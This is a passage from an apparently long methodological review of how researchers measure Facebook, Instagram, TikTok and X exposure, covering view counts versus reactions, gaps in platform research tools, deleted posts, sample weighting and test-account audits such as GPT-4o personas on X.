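| 19 September 2021 | 29 August to 3 October 2021 | −51% | Tests in four more countries, 19 days earlier; tests in "more countries", 24 days later |
| 1 January 2023 | 30 October 2022 to 12 February 2023 | −43% | Worldwide introduction, 166 days earlier |
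| 9 March 2025 | 2 March to 4 May 2025 | +135% | End of the policy, 61 days earlier |

Giglietto concludes that the policy reached Italy about ten months before Meta announced its worldwide introduction on 19 July 2022, probably during an expansion of the tests in autumn 2021. Meta's announcements fit this timing only loosely. *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) lists Costa Rica, Sweden, Spain and Ireland as the countries added on 31 August. Meta announced the expansion to further countries, which it did not name, on 13 October, ten days after the end of the range for the first break. Meta could have begun in Italy before announcing it. The cluster dated 14 November 2021, which Giglietto merged into this break, would fit the October announcement better.

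The period before the first break is also short. It covers only the 37 weeks from January to September, so there is no full earlier autumn to compare with the autumn of 2021. The percentages are differences between averages of whole periods, and there is no comparison group of non-political Italian pages. If views per post were falling for every kind of page, perhaps because recommended videos were taking up more of the feed, these data would not show it.

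Neither program's search found an agreed break at the worldwide introduction itself. Italy held a general election two months later, and the campaign raised politicians' views, which could have hidden a break. The end of that campaign is also the obvious explanation for the break in January 2023. Giglietto leans towards another explanation, that Meta suspended the policy for the election and then reactivated it, citing the break's strength and its precise timing at the turn of the year. But the timing isn't precise, since the detected dates span 15 weeks, and the end of an election would also be expected to produce a strong break. Giglietto accepts that one cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

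The best evidence that ranking affected views is the rebound in 2025. After Meta said it would gradually bring political content back, views per post rose by 135% for the re-elected members and 61% for the prominent politicians. They tripled for the new members, to well above their 2021 level, though many of these members weren't yet in parliament in 2021 and were presumably less well known then. A change in ranking probably explains much of the rebound, but it's less clear how much of the earlier 72% fall was due to ranking.

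### Fewer views per post, more views in total

A page can get fewer views per post and still gain views overall by posting more, as happened with the accounts that Giglietto calls extremist.

| Change from Jan–Sep 2021 to Jan 2023–Mar 2025 | Posts per week | Views per post | Total weekly views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-elected members | −26% | −72% | −80% |
| New members | +5% | −51% | −49% |
| Prominent politicians | −41% | −57% | −75% |
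| Extremist accounts | +62% | −24% | +14% |

The extremist accounts' total rose from 43.4 million views a week to 49.3 million. They had been far behind the prominent politicians (167.3 million) and the re-elected members (127.5 million), and they ended up ahead of both. (Multiplying their averages gives a rise of 22%, not 14%, because posts tended to get fewer views in weeks when these accounts posted more. The identity holds exactly within each week but not for averages over many weeks.)

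The timing casts doubt on Giglietto's suggestion that the accounts made up for their lower visibility by posting more. Their output barely changed during the 15 months after the first break, when a response to the policy should have begun, and it continued to climb after Meta ended the policy, to 140% above its starting level. The extra posts may also have reduced the views per post. If a page posts twice as often but its followers spend the same time on Facebook, its posts compete with one another, and views per post can fall without any change in the ranking.

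Per-post figures are therefore more useful for judging how the feed treated a typical post, and totals for judging how much of an account's material people saw. The re-elected members' recovery looks weaker when measured by total views. They posted 28% less in 2025 than in 2021, so although views per post had returned to 65% of their old level, total views were probably a little under half of theirs.

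### What counts as a view

View counts are much closer to exposure than reactions are, but they have flaws of their own.

With a threshold of 250 milliseconds, someone who scrolls past a post without reading it can add a view. Meta's documents also differ on how much of the post must be visible. According to Meta's answers to researchers' questions, the whole post must be visible, while Meta's *Data dictionary* also counts a post that covers at least half the height of the screen. The difference matters for long posts, which may not fit on a phone screen.

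Because repeat appearances count, views stay the same if the feed shows each post twice to half as many people.

Adding up views across accounts counts views of reshares twice. Suppose a post by one member of parliament appears on screens 10,000 times, including 4,000 times through a colleague's reshare. The original gets 10,000 views and the reshare 4,000, so the total for the two accounts is 14,000. This inflates the totals of groups whose members often share one another's posts. Giglietto mentions this double counting as a possible reason for the extremist accounts' high totals.

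Reshares may distort the reaction rate too. CrowdTangle's reaction counts left out reactions to reshares of a post. If the Content Library does the same, a view through a reshare adds to the view count but can't add to the reaction count. The rate would then rise if fewer views came through reshares, as could plausibly happen under a policy that gave less weight to shares. This might well explain some of the increase from 17.8 to 26.7 reactions per 1,000 views, but to explain all of it, a third of the views in early 2021 would have had to come through reshares and then disappear.

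The library gives no figure for posts with 100 views or fewer. Such posts made up 9.4% of those by the extremist accounts, 5.4% of those by re-elected members and 1.0% of those by prominent politicians. Giglietto estimated the missing view counts by fitting a curve, for each group, to the number of posts at each level between 101 and 500 views and extending it downwards. This gave averages of 44 to 56 views for these posts. The choice of estimation method hardly matters. Even if every extremist post without a figure had 100 views, or none, the group's average of about 10,600 would move by less than 10. Leaving these posts out would raise that average by about 10%. The estimates could be important in a study of small local pages, many of whose posts may have 100 views or fewer.

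The most serious problem for the Italian study is that the library combines paid and unpaid views, according to what Meta's support team told Giglietto. A post with 50,000 unpaid views and 200,000 from advertising would show 250,000. Meta's quarterly report, by contrast, leaves out views of ads. If politicians bought less promotion after 2021, their views would fall and their reaction rate would probably rise, because people react less to posts from accounts they did not choose to follow. Both changes occurred, but Giglietto considers this explanation unlikely, partly because the fall began ten months before the policy's announced date. However, that timing is also a reason to take causes other than the policy more seriously. Data on the politicians' advertising spending would help settle the question.

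A view count is a running total, and recent posts have had less time to accumulate views. Meta updates the counts daily for recent posts that are still attracting views and every five to seven days for older ones. It has no counts for Facebook posts from before January 2017 or Instagram posts from before October 2022, so view counts can't be used to study some well-known ranking changes.

### Links that people share but fewer people see

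The relation between engagement and exposure varies by type of content as well as over time. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) examined 130,448 links to news sites that circulated widely among American Facebook users between 2017 and 2022. They used data from Meta, provided through Social Science One, and corrected statistically for the random noise added to protect users' privacy. "Views" here means the estimated number of different people who had the link in their feed. The links averaged 15.3 million viewers and about 138,000 sharers each.

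Views and shares had a correlation of 0.73. Giglietto and Marino then used a regression to estimate how many extra viewers went with each extra share, among links with the same number of clicks, the same rating from NewsGuard (a company that scores news sites on journalistic standards) and equally partisan audiences. The estimate for the whole period was 56 extra viewers per share. The quarterly estimates fell by about a third, from 70.8 at the end of 2017 to 45.6 in the third quarter of 2020, then rose to 53.9 in early 2021. Someone who used shares as a stand-in for views would have missed these changes.

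Among links with the same number of shares and clicks, those with more partisan audiences had fewer viewers. Each standard deviation of partisanship was associated with about 2.3 million fewer viewers, or 15% of an average link's audience. This gap reached 2.9 million in the third quarter of 2020, shortly before the week Schultz used for his reach lists. Links with higher NewsGuard scores had more viewers, and the difference grew from about 31,500 viewers per point in the second quarter of 2020 to 76,900 a year later.

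This partly supports Facebook's position in the 2020 dispute. Lists based on engagement probably did exaggerate how many people saw partisan pages compared with mainstream news. But given a correlation of 0.73, Schultz went too far in saying that engagement does not predict reach. Facebook's own ranking may also have produced some of the gap. Giglietto and Marino argue that if partisan links reached fewer people only because like-minded users shared them with one another, the gap would have been fairly stable, but it widened when Facebook was reportedly taking emergency measures around the election. This evidence is suggestive, but the links were different in every quarter, and partisan stories in an election summer may have circulated within narrower groups than those of a quieter year, even under the same ranking.

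### How the US news study checked its reactions

Talaga and colleagues, whose nine-year study of American news pages relies on reactions, did compare them with views where they could. They had view counts only for posts from the Content Library, which they had used to fill in days when their main data supplier returned nothing for an outlet. Among these posts, reactions and views had a correlation of 0.79, against 0.42 for comments and views. The straight line that fitted best was

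views = 54,740 + 50.62 × reactions

and it accounted for 63% of the variation in views. They concluded that reactions were a valid and reliable proxy.

The check shows that posts with many reactions usually had many views. Because it pools posts from different dates, it does not show that the reaction rate stayed the same from year to year, which is necessary for using reactions to track views over time. If each reaction corresponded to exactly 50 views in the first half of the data and exactly 25 in the second, the correlation over the whole period would still be about 0.95 with reaction counts as uneven as these. Such a change can happen, as the Italian figures show: the re-elected members had 56 views per reaction in early 2021 and 29 in 2025.

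Typical reactions to a news post fell from 2,397 to 520, or by 78%. Using the fitted line to convert these numbers into views gives about 176,000 before and 81,000 after, a fall of 54%. This is no better than 78% as an estimate of the fall in views, since the line predicts nearly 55,000 views for a post with no reactions and so clearly describes ordinary posts poorly. But the difference shows that even when two measures are highly correlated, they may not change by the same percentage.

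The problem also affects the 78% rise in reactions to the non-news comparison pages. The Italian members' reaction rate rose by 93% between 2021 and 2025. If the rate rose by a similar amount on the American comparison pages, their views could have stayed flat or even fallen.

The Washington Times (2023), citing a *Wall Street Journal* report on internal documents, says that Meta's harsher demotion of sensitive topics reduced views of publishers such as CNN and Fox News. This supports the idea that views of news fell, but doesn't show by how much. A better check would be to calculate reactions per view separately for each year and each group of pages. The Content Library has view counts going back to 2017, which covers the whole period of the policy on political content.

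## How representative are the pages and posts that can be studied?

Even an exact view count describes only one post, so a researcher who uses such counts to make a claim about news on Facebook has to generalise to posts that are not in the data. Whether that works depends on how the population, the sampling frame and the sample relate to one another. The population is everything the claim is about, for example all posts by American news pages. The sampling frame is the set of accounts or posts from which a study could have drawn its data, such as the pages that the Meta Content Library covers. The sample is what the study actually drew.

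A researcher who draws a poor sample from a good sampling frame can draw a better one, but drawing more posts doesn't help if part of the population is missing from the frame. For example, even a random sample of ten million posts will contain none from small accounts if the library excludes them.

### Nobody has a list of news pages

Talaga and colleagues picked their 40 American news outlets by hand because, as far as they know, complete lists of the news outlets on Facebook in a given country are hard to get or do not exist. Pollsters, by contrast, can often start from an electoral roll or a list of addresses. Even with a complete list, the researchers would have had to decide whether to give every outlet the same chance of selection or to favor those with more posts, views or reactions. They might have needed to download every outlet's posts first to get those numbers. It is also unclear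 which pages count as news outlets, since the main source of news in some towns may be a page about traffic accidents and lost dogs.

Researchers can get closer to a full list by compiling it from directories. Pehlivan, Park and colleagues (2025) did this for Canada in *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch*. They took the national and local outlets in the Media Cloud database and checked by hand that each was Canadian and still operating, which left about 860. Of these, 793 had a Facebook account but only 63 were on TikTok, so "Canadian news" is a very different set of organisations on the two platforms. An entity stays on the list only if it has posted somewhere in the past 12 months, so using such a list to reconstruct earlier years would leave out outlets that have since closed.

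*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* started from users instead. It asked 1,115 Americans for the pages and groups they followed, and got 251,220. CrowdTangle could not handle that many, so the researchers took a random 10%, of which about 17,000 had posted at least once. A language model classified these by name and found 1,051 that looked like news, which suggests that the full set contained roughly 10,000 news pages and groups. Some of them are probably news in name only, but that is still far more than 40.

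The 40 outlets are all national, so the local station with the flood photo would not have been eligible. Their median follower count in April 2025 was about 4.5 million, and the smallest, *Quillette*, had 50,000. Talaga and colleagues acknowledge that small, local and new outlets might have fared differently. There is reason to expect this, because Meta's policy targeted political content, and a page that mostly reports on weather and school closures has less of it.

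The statistical model can't solve this problem, because its margins of error reflect how much the 40 outlets vary. The researchers chose those outlets deliberately, so the margins apply to other outlets only to the extent that those outlets resemble the 40.

### Recording a feed, then asking for it back

Researchers who use a platform's own research tool normally can't tell what is missing from it, because they have nothing to compare it with. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) made a comparison possible by recording two feeds themselves and then requesting the same posts from the platforms' research tools.

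The study used one test account on each platform. The Instagram account browsed the Explore feed from 16 July to 6 November 2024, around the US presidential election, and the TikTok account browsed the For You feed from 8 January to 25 February 2025, around the German federal election. Each test account followed political accounts, and a language model assessed the relevance of the posts in its feed so that the software could like the relevant ones. The accounts collected over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours of scrolling. The software saved everything the browser received at the moment of recommendation, so posts that later disappeared stayed in the record.

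Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for these posts in TikTok's Research API and the Meta Content Library. This was simple for TikTok, because its API accepts the identification number in a video's web address. Meta's library uses its own identifiers, so they first matched the accounts and then searched for each post's caption. They manually checked 35 posts that shared captions with others and 79 that had no caption.

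In a comparison of all posts, political or not, the tools returned about 75% of those on TikTok and about 50% of those on Instagram. For each post, they returned 17% of the data fields a browser receives on TikTok and 42% on Instagram. The TikTok figure comes from a 2023 comparison, and the Instagram figure is based on a single post. Some of the missing Instagram fields have names like "sharing_friction_info" and "integrity_review_decision". Instagram doesn't document them, but if they mean what they seem to, they would be among the few pieces of direct evidence of the platform intervening in a post's distribution.

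Much of the Instagram loss has to do with follower thresholds. Meta includes an account in its library only if it has enough followers, and it has lowered the bar twice. Bekavac and Mayer applied each threshold to the Instagram feed they had recorded:

| Minimum followers | Introduced | Posts in the recorded feed from accounts below it |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | 11 November 2024 | 11.45% |
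| 100 | 10 November 2025 | 2.47% |

Follower counts matter little in Explore, which recommends posts from accounts the user does not follow, and a small account can have one post that does very well. A threshold of 25,000 followers, though modest for a public figure, can therefore exclude a large share of views, as the first row shows. It would probably exclude a smaller share in a feed made up of followed pages.

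The 50% that Bekavac and Mayer could retrieve almost exactly matches the share from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, yet Meta had cut the threshold to 1,000 several months before they ran their queries. Under the lower threshold, accounts too small to be included would explain only about 11 of the missing 50 percentage points. Deleted posts and accounts that had gone private might explain the rest, or the 50% may largely reflect the old threshold, which had governed full access to the data for much of the study. Bekavac and Mayer do not try to divide the loss between causes because the platforms give no reason when a post is missing. At the current threshold of 100, the library probably covers much more than half of such a feed.

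The TikTok results are easier to interpret. On 4 March 2025, 77% of the recorded videos were still online, hardly more than the 75% that the API returned that spring. Most of the videos missing from the API had therefore probably disappeared from TikTok itself.

The two percentages also aren't a fair comparison between the companies, because the Instagram posts had had longer to disappear. They were between four and eleven months old when the researchers looked for them, while the TikTok posts were at most about five months old. The election and the type of feed also differed. The percentages also depend on the test accounts' interests, which determine which posts are counted. Both accounts were politically focused and located in Switzerland, and the posts were collected during election campaigns. An account that liked cooking videos would probably have received a mix of posts with different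 coverage. Bekavac and Mayer argue that using test accounts does no harm here because a post is either in the API or not, whoever saw it. That is true of any single post, but it doesn't make the percentages representative of what other accounts see.

Neither the recordings nor the research tools included Stories and live streams, which make up a large part of both apps. TikTok says a video may take 48 hours to enter its API, and Meta's library can take four days to add a new account, so a post that goes viral and disappears within a day may never appear in either.

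### Posts that disappear

Survivorship bias arises because deleted or removed posts are missing from the data, and it matters because posts don't disappear at random. Among the TikTok videos that Bekavac and Mayer classified as political, 54% were still online on 4 March 2025, compared with 79% of the others. Between a third and two fifths of the lost videos, depending on the date of the check, had more than 100,000 plays before they disappeared.

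These losses change the apparent make-up of the feed. About 9.7% of the recorded TikTok videos were political. Anyone who reconstructed the feed in March from the videos that were left would have found

0.097 × 0.536 ÷ 0.767 = 6.8%

and would have concluded that TikTok had recommended much less politics than it did.

The 54% seems to describe mostly videos that promoted the far-right party AfD, because the language model was instructed to score how favourably each TikTok video presented that party. The figure therefore does not apply to political videos in general. By nine days after the election, some supporters may have taken down their campaign videos or closed accounts they had opened for the campaign, and TikTok may have removed other videos for breaking its rules, but the data don't show which of these happened to a given video.

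Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025), in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, measured disappearance on a much larger scale. They worked out how TikTok assigns ID numbers to videos and requested nearly every number that could belong to the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. UTC on 10 April 2024. They estimate that this method finds more than 99% of posts, which makes it one of the few complete sampling frames outsiders have had for a large platform. Users had created about 12 million posts in that hour, but only 5.2 million were still accessible when the researchers collected them. According to TikTok's error messages, about 23% of the posts had been deleted, another 23% were visible only to their authors, about 7% were under review, and 1% had failed review.

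Most of those posts had few viewers. The most common view count among the surviving posts was around 100, so a typical post is very unlike a typical recommendation. A complete sampling frame of posts is ideal for studying what people upload, but a researcher studying what people watch would need to weight the posts by views.

Deletion also affects datasets that researchers already hold. TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever the API no longer returns, and Meta sends them lists of posts they must remove. Two teams that analyse the same election a year apart may therefore get different results from the same query, and neither can check the deleted posts.

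### Videos that are public but missing

Other tests have looked for videos that anyone can watch on TikTok but that its Research API doesn't return. For *TikTok's Research API*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) requested about 260,000 videos from the histories of users who had donated their data. At first the API returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The researchers visited the web pages of these missing videos and found that a little over a third were no longer public. They recovered others by changing their requests, because one deleted video in a batch of 100 could cause the API to leave out public videos in the same batch.

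The researchers estimated that one in eight of the original videos were public but unavailable. Some of these were still awaiting an individual check when the researchers stopped to write the report. A safer minimum is about 7% of the total, which counts only the 18,961 videos that had failed an individual check.

Part of the gap can be explained. The API's documentation states that it leaves out Canadian videos, so Pehlivan and colleagues have to scrape TikTok for their Canadian observatory. Almost 10,000 of the missing videos were advertisements. Videos by TikTok itself were also missing, including one with over 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to the bill to ban the app in the United States. But the researchers also found 73 apparently non-Canadian accounts that had at least five videos each in the data, and the API returned none of those videos.

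In a second test, they took the creators whose videos appeared on TikTok's German feed for logged-out visitors during one week in May 2025 and asked the API for ten random videos by each. The API returned all ten for 69% of the 339 creators. It returned none for five creators, including the British newspaper *The Sun*, which had 30 million followers. For the remaining 29% or so, it returned only some of the videos. These partial gaps are more of a problem for page-level time series because a few missing videos look just like a quiet week, whereas the absence of a large newspaper is easy to notice.

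Representativeness is harder to establish for studies that search by topic. In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to the Research API and two scraping tools throughout August 2025. The tools gave complete and consistent results only for requests for the latest videos by a named account. For hashtags and keywords such as "vaccine", the API and the scraper that could handle these searches returned videos from different periods and with different levels of popularity. Nobody outside TikTok can tell which set is more representative, because there is no list of all the videos on a topic.

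This favours page-level studies, which ask for accounts by name. But Jeon and colleagues tested only four accounts, those of Donald Trump, the Associated Press, Netflix and the political influencer Aaron Parnas. Agreement on four prominent accounts does not rule out the gaps that Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found among hundreds.

### The dataset without half of America

The best-known coverage failure involved data that Facebook had prepared for academics. Through Social Science One, it gave approved researchers a table of links that people had shared on Facebook, with the numbers of views, clicks and shares for each. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (September 2021) reported that the American figures covered only about half of the country's users, those who had engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to estimate their political leanings.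 The data for other countries did not appear to be affected.

Researchers had been using the table for two years. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto, who later carried out the study of Italian politicians, discovered the error by comparing the table with Facebook's first public report on widely viewed posts. Facebook apologised and began to correct the data. Some researchers said that they had lost months of work. The table alone would not have revealed the error, so an outsider could find it only because Facebook had published a second set of figures on the same subject.

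A few weeks earlier, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) had pointed out a different problem with the same data in a *Research note*. To protect privacy, Facebook had included only links that at least 100 people had shared publicly. In the Facebook data, 10% of American clicks in December 2018 went to fake-news sites, compared with 2.5% in Nielsen's representative panel of desktop users.

The researchers checked which links from a sample of the panel's clicks appeared in Facebook's table. They found 84% of the fake-news links, 50% of the links to other news and 23% of everything else, since people who click on a shopping advertisement rarely share it with the world. One can work out what a cut-off like this does to the panel's own figures:

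| Type of link | Share of clicks in the panel | Share that passes the cut-off | Product | Share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 84% | 2.1 | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 50% | 12.0 | 39% |
| Everything else | 74% | 23% | 17.0 | 55% |

The cut-off alone nearly triples the share of fake news. (The sample had 1,000 links, so the 84% rests on only about 25 fake-news links.)

The cut-off could explain 7%, but Facebook's table showed 10%. The missing users accounted for the difference. In an *Addendum* (2022), Allen and colleagues repeated the analysis with the corrected data and got exactly 7%. The users Facebook had left out clicked on fake news much less often, so the error had made the company look worse than it deserved.

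### By post, by page or by view

Even with complete data on a set of pages, a researcher has to decide how much each page should count. Suppose the set contains ten news pages. One belongs to a national broadcaster, one reposts other people's stories all day, and eight belong to local papers. The table gives invented figures for each group's share of the pages, posts and views, and for the change in reactions per post from one year to the next.

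| | Share of pages | Share of posts | Share of views | Change in reactions per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster | 10% | 10% | 70% | +20% |
| Reposting page | 10% | 80% | 25% | −10% |
| Eight local papers | 80% | 10% | 5% | −50% |
| **Weighted average change** | **−39%** | **−11%** | **+9%** | |

The last row is the sum of each group's change multiplied by its share. Weighted by page, for instance, the calculation is 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −39. All three averages are correct. The average by page is most useful to someone worried about the survival of local papers, and the average by view comes closest to the audience's experience. The average by post mostly describes the reposting page, which is rarely what anyone wants to know, but researchers get this average when they pool all the posts in one file and weight them equally.

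Real pages are nearly as uneven. In Talaga and colleagues' data, *Business Insider* published 9.5% of the news posts and received about 3% of the reactions, while Fox News published 3% of the posts and received about 17%. The researchers warn that simple averages over posts would mostly reflect the largest outlets, so their model weights the quality tiers equally.

Based on their yearly figures, average reactions fell by 70% from 2021 to 2024 if every post counts equally and by 71% if every tier does. The large fall therefore does not depend on the weights, but smaller changes do. From 2023 to 2024, reactions fell by 4% with posts weighted equally and rose by 2% with tiers weighted equally, because low-quality outlets gained reactions while high-quality outlets, which post the most, lost them.

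### What weights can repair

Weighting can also correct a sample whose proportions are wrong. Each member of a group gets the weight

weight = the group's share of the population ÷ its share of the sample

If local papers made up 60% of news pages but only 20% of a sample, weighting would count each sampled local paper three times. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* uses this kind of weighting because its panel had too many women and too few people under 25.

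The formula works only if the researcher knows the group's share of the population and the sample includes some of the group's members. Census data provide that share for young adults, but nobody provides it for news pages. The 40 outlets include no local papers, so no weight could make the sample represent them. Weights could not have fixed the Facebook table for the same reason. A researcher could have adjusted it to match the age and sex of Americans, but it would still have left out everyone without a detectable political leaning.

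When posts have been lost, weighting the remaining ones can correct the proportions of each kind but cannot recover what the lost posts contained. Because Bekavac and Mayer had recorded the TikTok feed as it appeared, they knew how many videos of each kind were gone. Counting each surviving political video 1.87 times (1 ÷ 0.536) and each of the others 1.26 times would restore the political share to 9.7%. But if TikTok had removed the most extreme videos, the weighted sample would still make the feed look less extreme than it was. Without the original recording, the researchers could not have corrected the proportions either.

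### A biased sample that stays the same

A study of change over time can often manage with a sample that doesn't represent the population, provided that it misses the same things throughout. For any total, such as the number of posts or views,

observed change = true change × (coverage after ÷ coverage before)

where each change is a ratio of later to earlier and coverage is the share of the true total that the data capture. If a library always captures 40% of views, and views halve, the library's total halves as well. The 40% cancels out, and the researcher doesn't even need to know it.

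Changes in coverage can be mistaken for changes in recommendations. Meta lowered the follower threshold for eligible accounts from 25,000 to 1,000 on 11 November 2024, six days after the US presidential election. In a feed like the one Bekavac and Mayer recorded, this would have raised the share of posts from eligible accounts from 50.65% to 88.55%. A team counting eligible posts each month would have seen a 75% rise just after the vote, even though Instagram's recommendations had not changed.

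Researchers can avoid this problem by following a fixed list of accounts that were above the threshold all along. They can reduce the effect of deletions by collecting every post at the same age, say two weeks, so that old posts have not had more time to disappear than new ones. Pehlivan and colleagues store the collection date with every record, which lets researchers check this later. Gaps in the supplied data are harder to prevent, but researchers can find them. Talaga and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of outlet and day and compared the number of posts in their main data with the number visible on Facebook. The counts matched closely except on days when their supplier had returned nothing.

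The bias in a fixed list depends on when the researcher draws it up. Pages chosen because they were big at the start have more room to shrink than to grow, while pages chosen because they are big today have usually been growing. The list of 40 news outlets doesn't clearly have either bias. It includes BuzzFeed News, which closed in April 2023, so the researchers did not choose only outlets that survived.

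A sample that is stable within each group may still not support comparisons between groups. Allen and colleagues advise against using the Facebook table to compare fake news in India and in a small country, because a link reaches 100 public shares far more easily where there are more people to share it. They consider it reasonable to study widely shared fake news in the United States on its own. Similarly, reactions to the 40 outlets can show how those outlets fared from year to year, but not whether local news lost as much. Since the Content Library now includes pages with as few as 100 followers, researchers with access could sample local pages to find out.

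## What can test accounts show?

Counts on public pages combine the behaviour of a whole audience, so they can't show whether the platform treats some kinds of users differently from others. Researchers test this by running their own accounts. Suppose two new accounts follow the same people, react to posts by the same rules and open the app at the same moment, but one lists the user's age as 25 and the other as 55. The news, the supply of posts and the user's tastes are the same for both. If many such pairs show the same difference between the two feeds, the platform must be responding to the stated age.

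Test-account studies need many pairs of accounts because identical accounts don't get identical feeds. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two accounts that did exactly the same things and found that the hashtags in their feeds were, on average, only 10% similar.

### How researchers build an audit

1. They register the accounts, often through proxy servers, which make an account appear to be somewhere else. Mosnar and colleagues found that some of their proxies were not in the advertised country. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, avoided this problem by using machines in the country.
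2. They give each account a history of follows or viewing. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning channels, then checked that their feeds had taken on the intended leaning before measuring anything else.
3. They fix how the account will behave, either with a script ("watch any video with these hashtags twice") or by letting a language model choose.
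4. They record the feed. This can itself change the feed, because TikTok videos start playing as soon as they load. The comment-section audit therefore collected recommendations without playing them, and *Empire Amplifier* used each account only once.
5. They label the posts, usually with software, because there are too many for people to read.
6. They compare groups of accounts that differ in one respect. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) clones its TikTok accounts after a shared first run, so that it can compare the app's feed controls from the same starting point.

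Much of this method comes from studies of YouTube, which critics said led viewers step by step to extremist videos. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, trained accounts on videos of one political leaning, then recorded their homepages and followed the "up next" suggestions. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) examined whether an account could get out of such a bubble.

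Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, argued that whether a recommender makes someone's viewing more biased depends on what that person would have watched without it, so biased recommendations alone don't show this effect. Their bots first replayed 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then continued with that history, while three others picked recommended videos by a fixed rule. Across 125 histories, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those watched by the bots that followed the real histories. The difference was largest for heavy viewers of far-right channels. The histories date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube had changed its recommendations, so the result may not apply to earlier years. Chandio, Pirwani Dar and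 Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, found that auditors' design choices also affect the recommendations they record.

### Fourteen personas on X

A bot that replays someone's history can't react to new posts, and a scripted bot reacts crudely. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose the reactions instead. They used census data and a Pew Research Center typology of Americans' politics to write 14 personas, each with an age, gender, race, education, home and political outlook. GPT-4o received the persona and one tweet at a time, and chose whether to like the tweet, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

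The aim was to measure X's response to a signal while holding behaviour fixed:

Δ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is an outcome, such as the toxic share of the feed. S is a signal available to X, such as stated age, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of it. π is the rule for behaviour, here the persona prompt, and E is the expected value. If toxic tweets make up 6% of the feed for accounts that give their age as 55 and 5% for otherwise identical accounts aged 25, Δ is one percentage point. In most audits, a "conservative pensioner" and a "progressive student" differ in both S and π, so a difference between their feeds could come from either. Accounts with the same π can still act differently once X shows them different tweets to react to, and Δ includes the effects of those actions.

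The study's abstract lists 1,120 accounts, or 80 per persona, but 294 failed verification at sign-up and 826 took part. From 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November, each account was scheduled to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes, half the time in the ranked For You feed and half in the chronological Following feed. This produced over 200,000 exposures. The study measured amplification by comparing a type of tweet's share of the For You feed with its share of the Following feed.

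| Type of tweet | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%† | −1.4%† | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%† |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4%† | −11.0% | +38.4% |

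† The 95% interval includes zero.

Ranking amplified right-leaning tweets about equally for both groups, which one would not expect if X simply showed people more of what they agree with. An earlier audit of X during the same election, summarised by Efstratiou and colleagues, used 120 test accounts and found that right-leaning accounts gained most from recommendations from outside the accounts a user follows. The two audits were designed differently, but both suggest that X's recommendations favoured right-leaning content during that period.

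The 80% amplification of toxic tweets for left-leaning accounts is the most striking figure, but it is an increase from a small base. Eight personas lean left and six lean right. If the participating accounts were split in the same proportion, the amplification figures imply that toxic tweets made up about 3.5% of the Following feed and 6.3% of the For You feed for left-leaning accounts, a difference of roughly three tweets per hundred. For right-leaning accounts, they made up a little over 4% of both feeds. The interval for the 80% figure runs from 50% to 110%, which is probably too narrow because it comes from resampling only eight personas.

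The accounts' behaviour may have contributed to the difference. They opened the replies to 57% of tweets, which few people would do, and X may treat this as a sign of interest. If GPT-4o, playing a progressive, opened the replies to offensive tweets especially often, X could have shown it more such tweets. Morosini and colleagues accept that the model's behaviour may affect the amount of amplification.

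### Whom the accounts followed

A chronological baseline depends on whom the account follows, as the last row of the table illustrates. The same back-calculation implies that widely followed authors supplied about 80% of the Following feed for left-leaning accounts but only 44% for right-leaning ones. In the For You feed, the shares were about 71% and 61%, so X's ranking brought the two groups closer together. The amplification figures seem to show X promoting these authors to conservatives and hiding them from progressives, but they have opposite signs because the groups' baselines were so different.

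When the accounts were set up, they chose whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions. They followed only 13 more authors in 243,259 later decisions. Any political lean in those suggestions would therefore affect both feeds, so comparing them would not reveal it. Right-leaning tweets outnumbered left-leaning ones by more than two to one in the Following feeds, although most personas leaned left. X's suggestions could explain this, but so could the news of Donald Trump's victory or errors in labelling the tweets.

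### Changing an age, a place or a name

Within each persona, a quarter of the accounts kept the original profile, and the other three quarters had a different age, location or gender. The prompt stayed the same. X could see the age from the birth date, and could infer the location from the IP address and the gender from the display name. For each account and day, the researchers calculated the share of the For You feed that a type of tweet made up and subtracted its share of the Following feed. They then tested whether changing the profile altered this difference.

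Averaged over all personas, the three signals hardly changed the mix of tweets. Of 18 estimates (three signals for six types of tweet), two were significant at the 5% level. An older age raised the share of toxic tweets by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the share of polarising tweets by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

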